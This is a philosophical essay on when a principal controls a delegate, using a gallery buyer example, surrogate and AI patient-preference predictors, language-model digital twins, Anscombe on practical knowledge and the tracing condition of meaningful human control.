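Now suppose Ines has retired and sends Tom to buy a drawing for her bedroom. She has no gallery, customers or staff, and she wants the drawing because she likes it. Baum and colleagues limit their reply to principals whose reasons come with a role, so it doesn't cover her. Even if "private collector" counted as a role, it would require only that she choose what she likes. It would be strange if Ines lost control over Tom by retiring, when her wishes now matter more than they did.

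It may help to consider the delegate's role instead. Tom has agreed to buy for Ines, so her wanting the drawing is a normative reason for him to buy it. This reason is agent-relative, because he has it only because he buys for her. The rival dealer doesn't have it, even if he knows just as well what she wants. Tom has it whether the drawing is for the gallery or the bedroom. In the better-judgement case, he responds to the quality of the lot but not to this reason.

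A utilitarian could reply that agreements matter only because keeping them usually has good results. Software also poses a difficulty, since a program that can't make agreements can't acquire reasons by making them. But its designers can make its behaviour depend on what a particular user wants, and the user can adopt it for that purpose. Its behaviour then depends on the user's wishes much as it would under an agreement, whether or not the program has reasons of its own.

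### When the principal's reasons don't settle the matter

Even the right person's reasons may not determine what a delegate should do. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, but they don't seem exactly equal. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would make it the better choice, and for many people it wouldn't.

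Underdetermination occurs when the reasons don't favour either option and the options aren't equally good. The lack of a common unit isn't enough to cause it. Justice has no unit, but an immigration policy that rejects applicants because of their names is clearly less just than one with fair quotas.

If the drawing and the bronze are like this for Ines, Tom can't find the right choice by studying her more carefully. Calculation won't help either. He could give each reason a number for its place on the scale from proximal to distal, but Kozlovski objects that this may invent a unit of measurement where none exists. An officer responding to a mutiny over unpaid wages, for example, has to balance justice against expedience, and deterrence against reconciliation. A program could assign weights to these and calculate an answer, but it would be absurd to think that answer was the best one.

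Kozlovski discusses two ways people might make such choices. If the standard is vague, they can pick a more precise version of it. "Good for the collection" might mean filling its gaps or raising its average quality, and once Tom picks one of these, he may know which lot to buy. The second way comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks that options can be "on a par", which is different from being better, worse or equal. A person can then commit herself to one of the options, which gives her a new reason to choose it. Chang believes that people shape their own lives by making such commitments.

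Neither method is easy to use on someone else's behalf. If Tom decides what "good for the collection" means, he is deciding what the collection is for, and Ines may expect to decide that herself. If Chang is right, the commitment has to come from Ines. Tom can commit himself to bronzes, but it's hard to see how that would give her a reason to want them.

When Ines's reasons don't settle which lot to buy and Tom decides himself, she still has some control. Her reasons rule out most of the lots in the sale, and if they changed, he would be choosing among different lots. She therefore controls whether the gallery gets one of the suitable lots, but not which one. A single choice may hardly matter. But if Tom makes forty such choices and picks the bronze each time, the collection will reflect his taste, although Ines could not fault any one purchase. He could prevent this by tossing a coin, but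 she might not want a collection chosen partly by chance either.

Tom could also stop and ask her. Some researchers think that AI systems should make no recommendation when the reasons don't settle the matter. Kozlovski replies that this could make the systems much less useful if such cases are common. That loss of usefulness may be acceptable when the stakes are high. Suppose a program recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another and mentions only the first patient's age. The doctor can't justify the decision with that explanation, because other factors favour the second patient. The doctor needs to know that the reasons didn't settle the choice and what trade-off the program made.

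It can be hard for a delegate to tell whether the principal's reasons leave the choice open. Baum and colleagues recommend that principals go back over cases in which an AI program had to choose between considerations without guidance. A principal's reaction may show that she is uncertain herself, or that she has a definite view she had never put into words. In the second case, her reasons did settle the matter, but the delegate didn't know them well enough.

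## What must the delegate know about the principal's preferences?

Tom acts on what he believes Ines wants. If the belief is false, he will buy the wrong lot, however loyal he is. It is less obvious whether he has to know what she wants or whether a true belief is enough. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says that a guide with only a true belief about the road to Larissa will get travellers there as well as one who knows the way. If Ines cared only about preference match, a true belief about what she wants would likewise serve her as well as knowledge.

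### Right by accident

Suppose Ines tells Tom over lunch that she adores the Heron. She means a restaurant, but Thursday's sale includes a drawing of a heron, and Tom concludes that she wants the drawing. She does, though she has never told anyone. His belief is true and perhaps reasonable, and reasonableness matters in American law. He buys the drawing because he thinks she wants it, so his motive is fine. But if she had wanted the bronze instead, she would still have praised the restaurant, and he would still have bought the drawing.

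Philosophers have proposed two conditions that exclude accidents of this kind. Robert Nozick required a belief to be sensitive, which in Tom's case means:

$$\text{if Ines did not want the drawing, Tom would not believe that she wanted it}$$

Ernest Sosa and others have argued that a belief should instead be safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false. We test this by checking whether the belief is still true in slightly different situations where Tom forms it in the same way. The belief he formed over lunch is not sensitive. It isn't safe either, because Ines could easily have preferred the bronze.

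In the old-habit case, the two conditions can give different results. Tom relies on what Ines wanted last year, and she has not changed. If she has loved drawings for thirty years and was never likely to stop, his belief that she wants one is safe. But if she had stopped liking drawings in the spring, he would still believe that she wanted one, so his belief isn't sensitive to changes in her preferences since he last asked. It is sensitive to earlier differences, because if she had collected only bronzes all her life, he would have found that out last year and would be buying bronzes now.

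Now suppose Tom has never met Ines. He has read that nine in ten gallery owners of her age and training prefer drawings to bronzes, and he infers that she does too. He is right again. But if she had been an exception, he would have read the same figure and bought the same drawing. So his belief is not sensitive, and a one-in-ten chance of error seems too large for it to be safe. If the figure were 999 in 1,000, the belief might count as safe, but it still wouldn't be sensitive.

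Many philosophers now think that knowledge requires safety rather than sensitivity. One reason is Sosa's example of someone in a high-rise who drops a bag of rubbish down the chute and believes that it will soon be in the basement. He would believe the same thing if the bag had snagged on the way down, yet most people would say he knows where it is going. By the safety standard, Tom may well know what Ines wants in the old-habit case.

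Even so, Ines doesn't control what Tom buys unless his belief about what she wants is sensitive. The negative conditional requires that the gallery would not get the drawing if she didn't want it. Since Tom buys whatever he believes she wants, this is true only if he would then have believed something else. A safe belief isn't enough, because it may be safe only because her preference is unlikely to change, which leaves open what he would do if it did. So a delegate can know what his principal wants and serve her perfectly even if a change in her preference would not change what he does.

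Ines lacks control even if her preferences were never going to change, just as Pettit's prisoner is no freer to leave if he is certain to go on wanting to stay. One could object that she has then lost nothing worth having, and she may indeed have no reason to complain about the drawing. Her control in the old-habit case is also a matter of degree. If Tom asks her every January what she likes, she controls his purchases with a delay of up to a year, but if he never asks again, what she told him last year settles everything he will ever buy for her.

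Sensitivity is not quite enough. Suppose Ines marks the lots she wants in a catalogue that she usually locks in a drawer, and Tom buys only what he has seen marked. This week she happens to leave the catalogue where he can see it, and he sees that she has marked a drawing. If she hadn't wanted the drawing, she wouldn't have marked it, so his belief that she wants it is sensitive. But in almost any other week he would have missed the mark, so the positive conditional is false. Nozick's further condition for such cases, adherence, requires that in slightly different circumstances where Ines still wants the drawing, Tom still believes that she does.

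### Ninety matches out of a hundred

Ines can't inspect Tom's beliefs, but she can check how often his choices have matched her preferences. Even a good record of matches may tell her very little. Suppose she wants her delegate to decline 90 of the 100 lots in a sale and buy the other 10. Delegate X declines everything, which matches her preferences on 90 lots but gets her none of the 10 she wants. Delegate Y declines 80 of the 90 and buys 8 of the 10, which matches her preferences on only 88.

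| | Declines, of the 90 she wants declined | Declines, of the 10 she wants bought | Matches out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Y | 80 | 2 | 88 |

X matches her more often. To see whether either delegate's decisions vary with her preferences, we can compare how often he declines a lot when she wants him to and when she doesn't:

$$\text{X: } \frac{90}{90} - \frac{10}{10} = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{Y: } \frac{80}{90} - \frac{2}{10} \approx 0.69$$

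The better match therefore shows no dependence at all. Ines could get the same result as X by sending nobody to the sale. She might still prefer X if ten unwanted lots would bankrupt her, but that would be a reason to stop buying, not evidence that she controls X.

The figure of 0.69 doesn't prove that Y's decisions depend on Ines's preferences, either. A delegate who shared her taste would score 1. Or the ten lots she wants may be the best preserved, and Y may be looking only at condition. A better test would be to have Y choose from the same lots for a collector with quite different preferences. If he buys the same ones, he wasn't following Ines's preferences.

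### Families who decide for patients

The best evidence about human delegates comes from medicine. When a patient can't communicate, doctors often turn to a surrogate, who is a relative or someone else close to her. In many countries, the surrogate is supposed to use substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides this into the question of what the patient would have decided if she had been able to, and the moral claim that this decision is the right one.

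An unconscious patient can't say whether her surrogate is right, so researchers test people who can still answer. They describe a situation, such as a coma after a major stroke, and ask the patient whether she would want a ventilator or resuscitation. Separately, they ask the surrogate to predict her answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 such studies and found that surrogates were right about 68% of the time. The studies covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), a later article by the same researchers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment that would save the patient's life or keep her alive.

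It is hard to say how good 68% is. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes surrogates' accuracy as hovering around chance. That seems harsh if chance means a coin toss, which would be right half the time on yes-or-no questions. But a coin toss is too easy a comparison. If 68% of the patients' answers were refusals, a surrogate who always predicted refusal would do as well as the average surrogate without knowing anything about the patient. Like X's 90 matches, the 68% could have arisen even if the predictions did not depend on what the particular patient wants.

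Later research gives some reason to worry that surrogates' beliefs are not sensitive to patients' wishes. If they were, talking with the patient should make them more accurate. Yet *I Wish I Knew* (2025) reports that earlier discussions between patient and surrogate may not make predictions much more accurate, and that formally appointing the surrogate doesn't either. Discussion appears only to make surrogates less likely to admit that they don't know. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) found that people thought they should respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. A husband who predicts his wife's wishes by asking what he would want himself is close to the same-taste case. He will be right as long as the couple agree, and they may not notice that her view played no part in his prediction.

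### Statistics about similar patients

If surrogates do only moderately well, a computer might help predict what patients want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) traces the idea of a "patient preference predictor" to 2007 and the first full proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They suggested surveying large numbers of people about their circumstances, attitudes and the treatments they would want in various situations. Doctors could then enter an unconscious patient's characteristics, such as age, religion and education, and get the probability that she would want a given treatment.

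Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares this with a well-known legal puzzle. A blue bus hits Jane's car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the blue buses in her city and the Red Bus Company runs the other 1%. A somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the Red Bus Company. Jane's claim against the Blue Bus Company is still more likely than not to be true, which is all the civil standard of proof requires. But the overwhelming majority of American courts would not find against the company on such evidence, and most legal scholars think that raising its share to 999 buses in 1,000 wouldn't help.

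As a medical parallel, Sharadin imagines a use of the predictor that nobody recommends. A patient has refused extensive palliative care in an advance directive, a document stating which treatments she wants if she can't speak for herself. The hospital gives her the care anyway, because 99.94% of people like her prefer it. She seems to have a serious complaint, but it is hard to say what it is. People are sometimes wrong about their own preferences, so if the percentage is high enough, overriding the directive makes her more likely to get what she wants. And if she wrote the directive only to get the treatment she prefers, it would be odd for her to insist on it for its own sake.

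Sharadin considers two responses. One is that the hospital violates her autonomy by treating her preferences as if her age and education had caused them. The other, which Sharadin finds more tempting, is that the complaint is an illusion. Suppose a dinner guest brings his host wine because he knows that she listens to National Public Radio and that its listeners tend to prefer wine to ale. She might be offended if he said only that he knew what she listened to, because it would sound as if he thought listening to the station had caused her taste in drink. But if he explained that he only wanted to bring something she would like, she would have no good reason to stay offended. Sharadin concludes that anyone troubled by such evidence in court should also be troubled by it in hospital, and leaves open whether anyone should be.

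Another explanation is that the hospital's decision wasn't sensitive to what the patient wanted, and some philosophers of law have also explained cases like Jane's this way. If the patient had wanted palliative care, she would have written a different directive, but the hospital would have used the same percentage and made the same decision. She can complain that her wishes made no difference even if nobody insulted her, and even if the percentage had been higher. This also explains why the wine seems harmless, since a host doesn't normally expect to control what her guests bring, whereas a patient expects to control her treatment.

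This diagnosis counts against using statistics to override a directive, but hardly counts against using them when there is no other evidence of what the patient wants. If a patient left no instructions and has no family or friends, nobody at the hospital has a belief that is sensitive to what she wants. Ignoring the statistics would give her no control and would make her less likely to get the treatment she would have chosen.

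In *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions* (2019), Sharadin points out that the predictor's designers have to decide which facts about a patient to include and how to weigh them, and that there may be several reasonable ways to do both. Two hospitals with equally defensible models could then make different predictions about the same woman because of the designers' choices rather than hers.

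### A predictor trained on one patient

According to *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), the usual objection to the original predictor is that medical decisions should reflect the patient's own values, not correlations across a population. Earp and colleagues designed an alternative, the personalised patient preference predictor or P4, to meet this objection. They propose further training a large language model on one person's emails, blog posts, health records and questionnaire answers. Their opening case is a 26-year-old woman who suffers a severe brain injury and has left no directive. Six months later, doctors diagnose a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Statistics might show that most women like her would refuse tube feeding, while her own writing might indicate that she would want it to continue.

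Unlike demographic statistics, a predictor of this kind could be sensitive to the woman's own views, because she would presumably have written different emails if she had held different views. Whether it would be sensitive in practice is uncertain. The bioethicists Starke and Jox worry that the model might default to the most common opinion in its original training data, even if the patient held the opposite one. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply that this is a technical problem, since developers can adjust how strongly the further training affects a model. They add that only experiments will settle the question.

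Other critics object that people present a curated version of themselves online. Earp and colleagues accept this, but say that people may also give socially desirable answers when they plan their care with a doctor. Rzepinski and co-authors want certainty that a decision matches the patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues answer that no surrogate offers that either, and that they want the predictor to inform surrogates and doctors rather than replace them. This is a fair reply if the aim is to improve on current practice, but it doesn't show that the patient would be in control.

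Starke has since helped to build a simpler predictor, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025). The study used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. Accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' partners.

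So a model that could not tell apart two people with the same demographic profile predicted people's wishes better than their partners did. This may not be a reason to trust the model over the partner, because the partner may resemble Y and the model X. To find out, we would need to compare how often each predicts a refusal for people who would refuse resuscitation and for people who would want it. We would also need to know how common each answer was. If 65% of people wanted resuscitation, a model that predicted "yes" for everybody would be right 65% of the time.

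### How well do language models predict one person?

Researchers have recently tested language models on this problem by giving a model information about a real person and asking it to answer new questions as that person would. They call a model used this way a digital twin. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 studies with 1,784 Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. The new questions covered 164 outcomes, such as whether the person would share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

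Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the error is one-sixth of the scale and the accuracy is 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's for each outcome. The model was GPT-4.1.

| What the model had about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
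|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, without a model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy hardly depends on whether the model has any information about the person. With 500 of the person's answers, it was not significantly more accurate than with 14 demographic facts. The correlation is more informative because it compares answers to the same question across different people, just as we could test Y by giving him the same lots and a different client. Personal information does improve the correlation, so the twins' answers depend on the individual, but only weakly.

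Peng and colleagues explain how the two measures can diverge. Suppose one woman rates her feeling of lacking control at 2 out of 7 and another rates hers at 4. A model that answers 3 for both is off by one point each time. A model that answers 3 for the first and 5 for the second is also off by one point each time, but it correctly ranks the second woman's feeling as stronger.

Their results also bear on the worry that a model will fall back on its own default views. On average, the fully informed twins' answers were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person (0.175 of the scale away) than to the person's own (0.252 away). Peng and colleagues tried other models too, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation they got was 0.232. They mostly gave the model the personal information in its prompt, whereas Earp and colleagues propose further training. Peng and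 colleagues did try a version of GPT-4.1 with further training, but they trained it on the whole dataset rather than on one person's data.

More encouraging figures are often calculated differently. Earp and colleagues mention a study in which a model trained on interviews predicted people's attitudes with about 85% accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain that this figure is a ratio, the model's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduce their own earlier answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports an earlier test on 2,058 Americans in which the model's accuracy was 0.72 in absolute terms and 0.88 as a ratio, which implies that participants reproduced their own answers with an accuracy of only about 0.82. Dividing by Ines's consistency is sensible, since nobody could predict her answers perfectly if she changes them from week to week, but it doesn't separate X from Y.

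In some tasks, personal information helps more. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) tested how well models could predict a particular person's ratings of messages. Models without personal information were right 24% to 39% of the time, while digital twins, which were given personal information, were right in the low to mid 40s. Kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was near 0 for the models without personal information and between 0.18 and 0.24 for the digital twins.

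Delegates seem to be least accurate about people with unusual preferences. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked them to fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. On openness to experience, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for values drawn at random from the general population. But its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of the group and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most of these people were very open, so a model could do well by assuming that everybody was. Another model, Gemma, was no more accurate with the posts (an error of 0.49) than without them (0.47).

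Di Cursi and colleagues used old or small models, and models stronger than any in these tests have since appeared. All four sets of results also concern answers to questions, not choices that people had to live with. Still, they suggest that such a delegate serves typical principals best. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. If Ines has ordinary taste, she may be delighted with such a delegate, and she would find out how little her own preferences mattered only if she started to want something unusual.

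### How much, why and until when

For a lot at a fixed price, Tom may only need to know whether Ines wants it. At an auction, he also needs to know how much she wants it. If he doesn't know that she would stop at $3,000, her preference determines whether he starts bidding but not when he stops. He needs the same information to choose between the drawing and the roof. Earp and colleagues want their predictor to estimate how strong and how certain a patient's preferences are, and whether she cares more about which treatment she gets or how involved her family is.

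It is more controversial whether a delegate must know the principal's reasons. Starke and Jox think that respecting a patient requires understanding the reasoning behind her preferences. In reply, Earp and colleagues imagine a grandfather who wants doctors to withhold treatment if he is in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery. They say that knowing this helps even if nobody knows why he wants it. That is true if his situation fits the description. Suppose instead that he has a 30% chance of full recovery but will otherwise never speak again. His family can't tell what he would want unless they know what he was afraid of.

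Small differences between situations seem to matter to people. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 participants trained an AI program to make care decisions for them by working through a series of scenarios, and one said that "minute nuances" could change their choice. Nobody could list all of these nuances in advance, so a delegate who knows the principal's reasons can follow the principal's preferences in more situations than one who knows only the preferences.

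Earp and colleagues suggest that a language model could help here by citing evidence, such as an old email in which the patient said he never wanted to live the way a friend's father did after a stroke. Relatives could then judge whether the email was relevant. But some preferences have no further reasons behind them. If Ines just likes herons, Tom will learn more by showing her other drawings than by asking her why.

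Finally, a principal's preferences can change after the delegate learns them. In the care-planning study, 9 of the 15 participants revised at least one preference over five rounds. One of them lowered two ratings, for trade-offs involving pain and cost, from 5 to 1 after the fourth scenario. Some participants also used revisions deliberately to steer the program, so a revision may not always mean that a participant changed her mind. But if she did, a delegate who relied on her first-round answers would soon have been acting on preferences she no longer held.

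The problem is different for a patient who has lost the ability to decide, because substituted judgement aims at what she wanted when she could still decide, and that no longer changes. Old information misleads only if she changed her mind between giving it and losing capacity. Earp and colleagues point out that relatives also rely on fixed memories, and that a predictor could include data from the patient's last few weeks. But even recent data may not reveal a change of mind, since someone who has stopped wanting a ventilator may go on writing the same emails to the same people.

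Tom should know which of Ines's preferences are likely to change and what she would do differently if they did, and he should check for those differences before the sale. He doesn't have to predict when she will change her mind. If she stops liking drawings and gives no sign of it, he will buy the drawing on Thursday, as any other delegate would.

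## What must the principal know about the delegate?

Even if Tom knows exactly what Ines wants, she may know very little about what he is doing. In the known-preference case, she may not even have heard about Thursday's sale. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that people who act intentionally have a special kind of knowledge of what they are doing. If Ines acts through Tom, perhaps she needs this kind of knowledge too.

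### A director who never sees the site

Anscombe imagines a man who directs a building project only by giving orders. He can't see the site, and nobody reports to him. He has to imagine what stage the work has reached, which Anscombe admits would take superhuman powers. Yet he knows what the house is like, and she calls this practical knowledge. A visitor knows that the door is green from looking at it, while the director knows because he decided on a green door and ordered one, and his decision explains the colour. Anscombe takes from Thomas Aquinas the idea that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands".

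Anscombe argues that the director knows what the house is like, not only what it is like if the workers have obeyed him. She gives a simpler example, in which she writes "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. It would be odd for her to add "if nothing has gone wrong" when she says what she is writing. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, concludes that practical knowledge extends to what actually happens, not just to what the person intends. If the chalk fails or the workers disobey, the person lacks this knowledge, but the mistake is in performance, not judgement. On this reading, the director is the one who builds the house, because he decides what to do next at every step.

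Anscombe thought orders differ from intentions in at least one way. Hubbs (2016) explains in *Anscombe on Intentions and Commands* that both can fail because someone tries to carry them out and doesn't succeed, but an order can also fail because the other person refuses.

A principal seems unable to have practical knowledge of something she never ordered. The director has to decide everything, whereas Ines has left the choice of lot to Tom. Suppose she reads the catalogue on Thursday and correctly infers, from what she knows about him, that he is buying the drawing. Her preference caused the purchase, but her knowledge of the purchase didn't, since he would have bought the drawing even if she had never opened the catalogue. At most, she has practical knowledge that the gallery is adding to its collection, because she did decide that.

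Later philosophers have disagreed about how far such knowledge extends even when there is an order. Ben Laurence thinks a ship's captain can have practical knowledge that the crew is turning the ship to starboard, even if many of the sailors don't realise that they are helping to turn it. One objection is that the captain must think of his crew either as machinery or as people who act for their own reasons. In the first case, he knows only that he is turning the ship. In the second, his decision gives him practical knowledge only that he is giving the order. His knowledge that the crew is turning the ship then rests on ordinary evidence, namely that they are trained and paid to obey.

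Story (2020), in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, draws the boundary between people less sharply. In Story's example, a woman phones a colleague and directs him around their office until he finds a document. Story argues that her directions pass her intentions on to him, so his search is an exercise of her agency as well as his. The search might therefore fall within her practical knowledge. But this requires her to communicate an intention first, and Ines has communicated none about the drawing.

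So if control required practical knowledge of each act, Ines would have no control over the purchase. But Anscombe's thesis is controversial even for people acting alone. Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He doesn't know whether the tenth is legible, but if it is, he has made it intentionally. Carter argues against the thesis with a new kind of case that gives the person more control than Davidson's copier has. Blomberg (2018), in *Practical knowledge and acting together*, finds serious problems in extending the thesis to people who act together on a joint decision. If the copier can make the tenth copy intentionally without knowing he is succeeding, Ines can presumably control a purchase without knowing it is taking place.

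### Taking away what Ines knows

She may still need to know something more general about Tom, such as that she has a delegate, that he acts on her preferences, roughly what he will do, or that he would change course if she changed her mind. We can test whether she needs each piece of knowledge by removing it and leaving the rest of the known-preference case unchanged.

Suppose first that Ines doesn't know she has a delegate. Her late father left money for Tom to buy whatever she wants and deliver it anonymously, and she thinks the drawings come from admirers. Her preferences decide what arrives, so in Pettit's sense she has indirect control. But she has no plan that involves Tom, just as Anne had no plan that involved Bert when he killed Collin to please her. The drawings are like well-chosen presents, and it would be strange to say that she controls the person who sends them.

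A principal has to know that she has a delegate, at least when the arrangement begins. This holds even for Sen's unconscious patient, who doesn't know that anyone is deciding for her. If she appointed the responsible person while she was well, she knew then what she was setting up, and her plan can continue while she is unconscious. If the hospital picked him without her knowledge, her preferences may still determine her treatment, but she isn't controlling him.

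Next, suppose Ines knows that Tom buys for her but thinks he simply picks the best lots, when in fact he buys what she wants. Her preferences still determine the purchases, but she can't make use of this. If she wants a certain bronze, she may buy it elsewhere at twice the price because she assumes Tom would never choose it. Similarly, a driver who believes the autopilot is on isn't steering, even if the car is following her hands on the wheel. Ines would be in control as soon as she found out that Tom follows her preferences. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a principal who wrongly believes that her delegate follows her preferences will feel in control when she isn't.

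Ines needs to know much less about what Tom will do. She doesn't need to know which lot he will buy, and if she did, she would lose the benefit of delegating. But if she had no idea what sort of thing he might do, her preferences would be a poor guide for him. Suppose Tom would sell her favourite print to pay for the drawing. If she had known he might do that, she might not have wanted the drawing, or might have told him to leave the print alone. She needs to know enough to form preferences about the things he is likely to do. How much she needs to know depends on the stakes. A vague idea is enough if he is spending $2,000, but not if he can mortgage the building.

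Finally, suppose Ines thinks that Tom will keep buying drawings whatever she wants, although he would switch to bronzes if she came to prefer them. Her mistake doesn't affect her control on Thursday, since the purchase depends on what Tom would do, not on what she believes he would do. But it may affect her control later. If she comes to prefer bronzes, she may not tell Tom because she thinks there is no point. Tom relies on what she says, so he will then keep buying drawings, and her false belief will have become true because she held it. She therefore needs to know that Tom would respond to a change in her preferences more to keep control than to have it, and also to be justified in relying on him. A long run of purchases that she liked wouldn't give her this knowledge.

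### Do they have to know what the other knows?

Bratman requires common knowledge for shared intentions, so Ines and Tom share an intention only if each knows the relevant facts, knows that the other knows them, and so on. The known-preference case requires only that Tom know what Ines wants. If Ines doesn't know that he knows, she may send Rosa to buy the drawing as well, and Rosa and Tom may bid against each other until the gallery has paid double. If Ines does know but Tom doesn't realise it, he may stay at home because he expects her to send Rosa and doesn't want to bid against Rosa, and then nobody buys the drawing.

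Both failures can happen only because someone else might bid. If Tom is the only buyer and always goes, the gallery gets the drawing whether or not Ines knows what he knows. So control doesn't always require common knowledge, and in practice people rarely think more than two or three steps into what each knows about the other's knowledge.

What Ines's silence means depends on what she and Tom know about each other. If she has no idea what he is planning, he can infer nothing from her silence. But suppose she knows that he will buy the drawing unless he hears from her, and he knows that she knows this. Then he can reasonably take her silence as consent, and she can consent by staying silent. This brings the known-preference case close to the order case, although Ines still hasn't spoken.

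### The tracing condition

When the delegate is a machine, someone has to understand it. The theory of meaningful human control, which also requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, states this as its tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, require at least one person involved in designing or using the system to meet both of these requirements:

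- She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may justifiably hold her to account for those effects because of her role.

The name comes from the way philosophers trace responsibility back in time. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to cases involving several people and machines. A pilot whose collision-avoidance system leaves him no way to avoid a crash may be responsible because he failed to check beforehand whether it would let him do his duty. But he can't inspect everything himself. If he reasonably relied on engineers and inspectors who did their work badly, responsibility traces back to them.

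The technical requirement is demanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. This includes whether the weapon can comply with the law on that battlefield, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. To meet the moral requirement, the general must see herself as answerable for the weapon's actions. A regulation that makes her responsible isn't enough, and people who rely heavily on computers can lose that sense of responsibility.

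One person has to meet both requirements. Suppose the programmers know the weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that it is outside meaningful human control. They think tracing can help prevent harm as well as identify someone to blame, because a person who understands both the machine and her responsibility for it can act before harm occurs.

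The person who meets the tracing condition's two requirements need not be the principal. If Ines uses a program to buy art, an engineer at the company that made it could meet both while she understood nothing about it. The program would then satisfy the condition without Ines being in control. This is even clearer when the delegate is human. Tom understands what he can do and knows that people may blame him for it, so he meets both requirements himself in all six versions of the gallery story, including those in which he ignores Ines's wishes. The tracing condition is designed to ensure that some human is in control. For that human to be Ines, she needs at least a rough version of the knowledge herself, or has to get it from someone she has good reason to trust.

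It is also unclear whether she must know how the delegate reaches his decisions or only what he can do. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) adapts the tracing condition to science and requires scientists to be able to explain, by the standards of their field, how a result came about. Ratti also treats control as a matter of degree that increases with their understanding. Knowing how a system works matters most when circumstances change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but was only detecting snow in the background. Someone who knew its record but not its method would have trusted it to identify a husky in the snow. Similarly, if Ines knows that Tom goes by what she said last year, she can tell when he is likely to get it wrong, even without a theory of his mind.

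### Ignorance that is the principal's fault

Philosophers usually hold that people are responsible for something only if they controlled it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. They call the knowledge requirement the epistemic condition. The tracing condition includes a version of it, which requires only that someone be "in the position to understand" the system.

"Should have known" covers culpable ignorance. Suppose the drawing turns out to be stolen. If Tom showed Ines convincing forged papers, she has an excuse. If she told him she never wanted to know where anything came from, her ignorance is her own fault and hardly excuses her. Holly Smith called this a "benighting act", an earlier act or omission that leaves someone ignorant later. Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman set a stricter standard, on which ignorance is culpable only if it traces back to something the person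 did knowing it was wrong. By that standard, Ines may have an excuse if it had never occurred to her that art could be stolen.

Tom bought the drawing because his principal wanted it, and he would have bought something else if she hadn't. This is true both in the version where he forged the papers and in the one where she refused to look at them, so she had the same control over the purchase in each, though her responsibility for buying stolen property differs. A principal can't reduce her control over what her delegate buys simply by refusing to learn about it, and she may not escape responsibility either.

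### Working towards the Führer

The historian Ian Kershaw described how heavily Hitler's dictatorship relied on known preferences. He took the phrase "working towards the Führer" from a speech in February 1934 by Werner Willikens, an official in the Prussian agriculture ministry. Willikens said that Hitler could hardly order everything he intended to achieve, so everyone had a duty to work in the direction he would wish. He added that anyone who got this wrong would soon notice, while anyone who got it right might one day see his work become law.

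Kershaw used this to explain how Nazi policy grew steadily more extreme even though Hitler avoided paperwork and often left domestic policy to others. Officials and party members guessed what he wanted from his speeches and remarks, and competed to go furthest. Many were also pursuing careers or settling private scores. Some would have done the same things for their own reasons, so they weren't delegates in Tom's sense.

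In 1940, Hitler told the party leaders who governed the annexed parts of Poland that in ten years he wanted to hear that their territories were German, and that he would not ask about their methods. Two of them, Arthur Greiser and Albert Forster, both presided over expulsions and mass murder. But Greiser applied strict racial tests to decide who counted as German, while Forster reclassified large groups of Poles as German with little examination. Hitler's stated aim was enough to ensure that both would try to make their territories German by force, but it didn't determine which Poles they would expel and which they would register as Germans.

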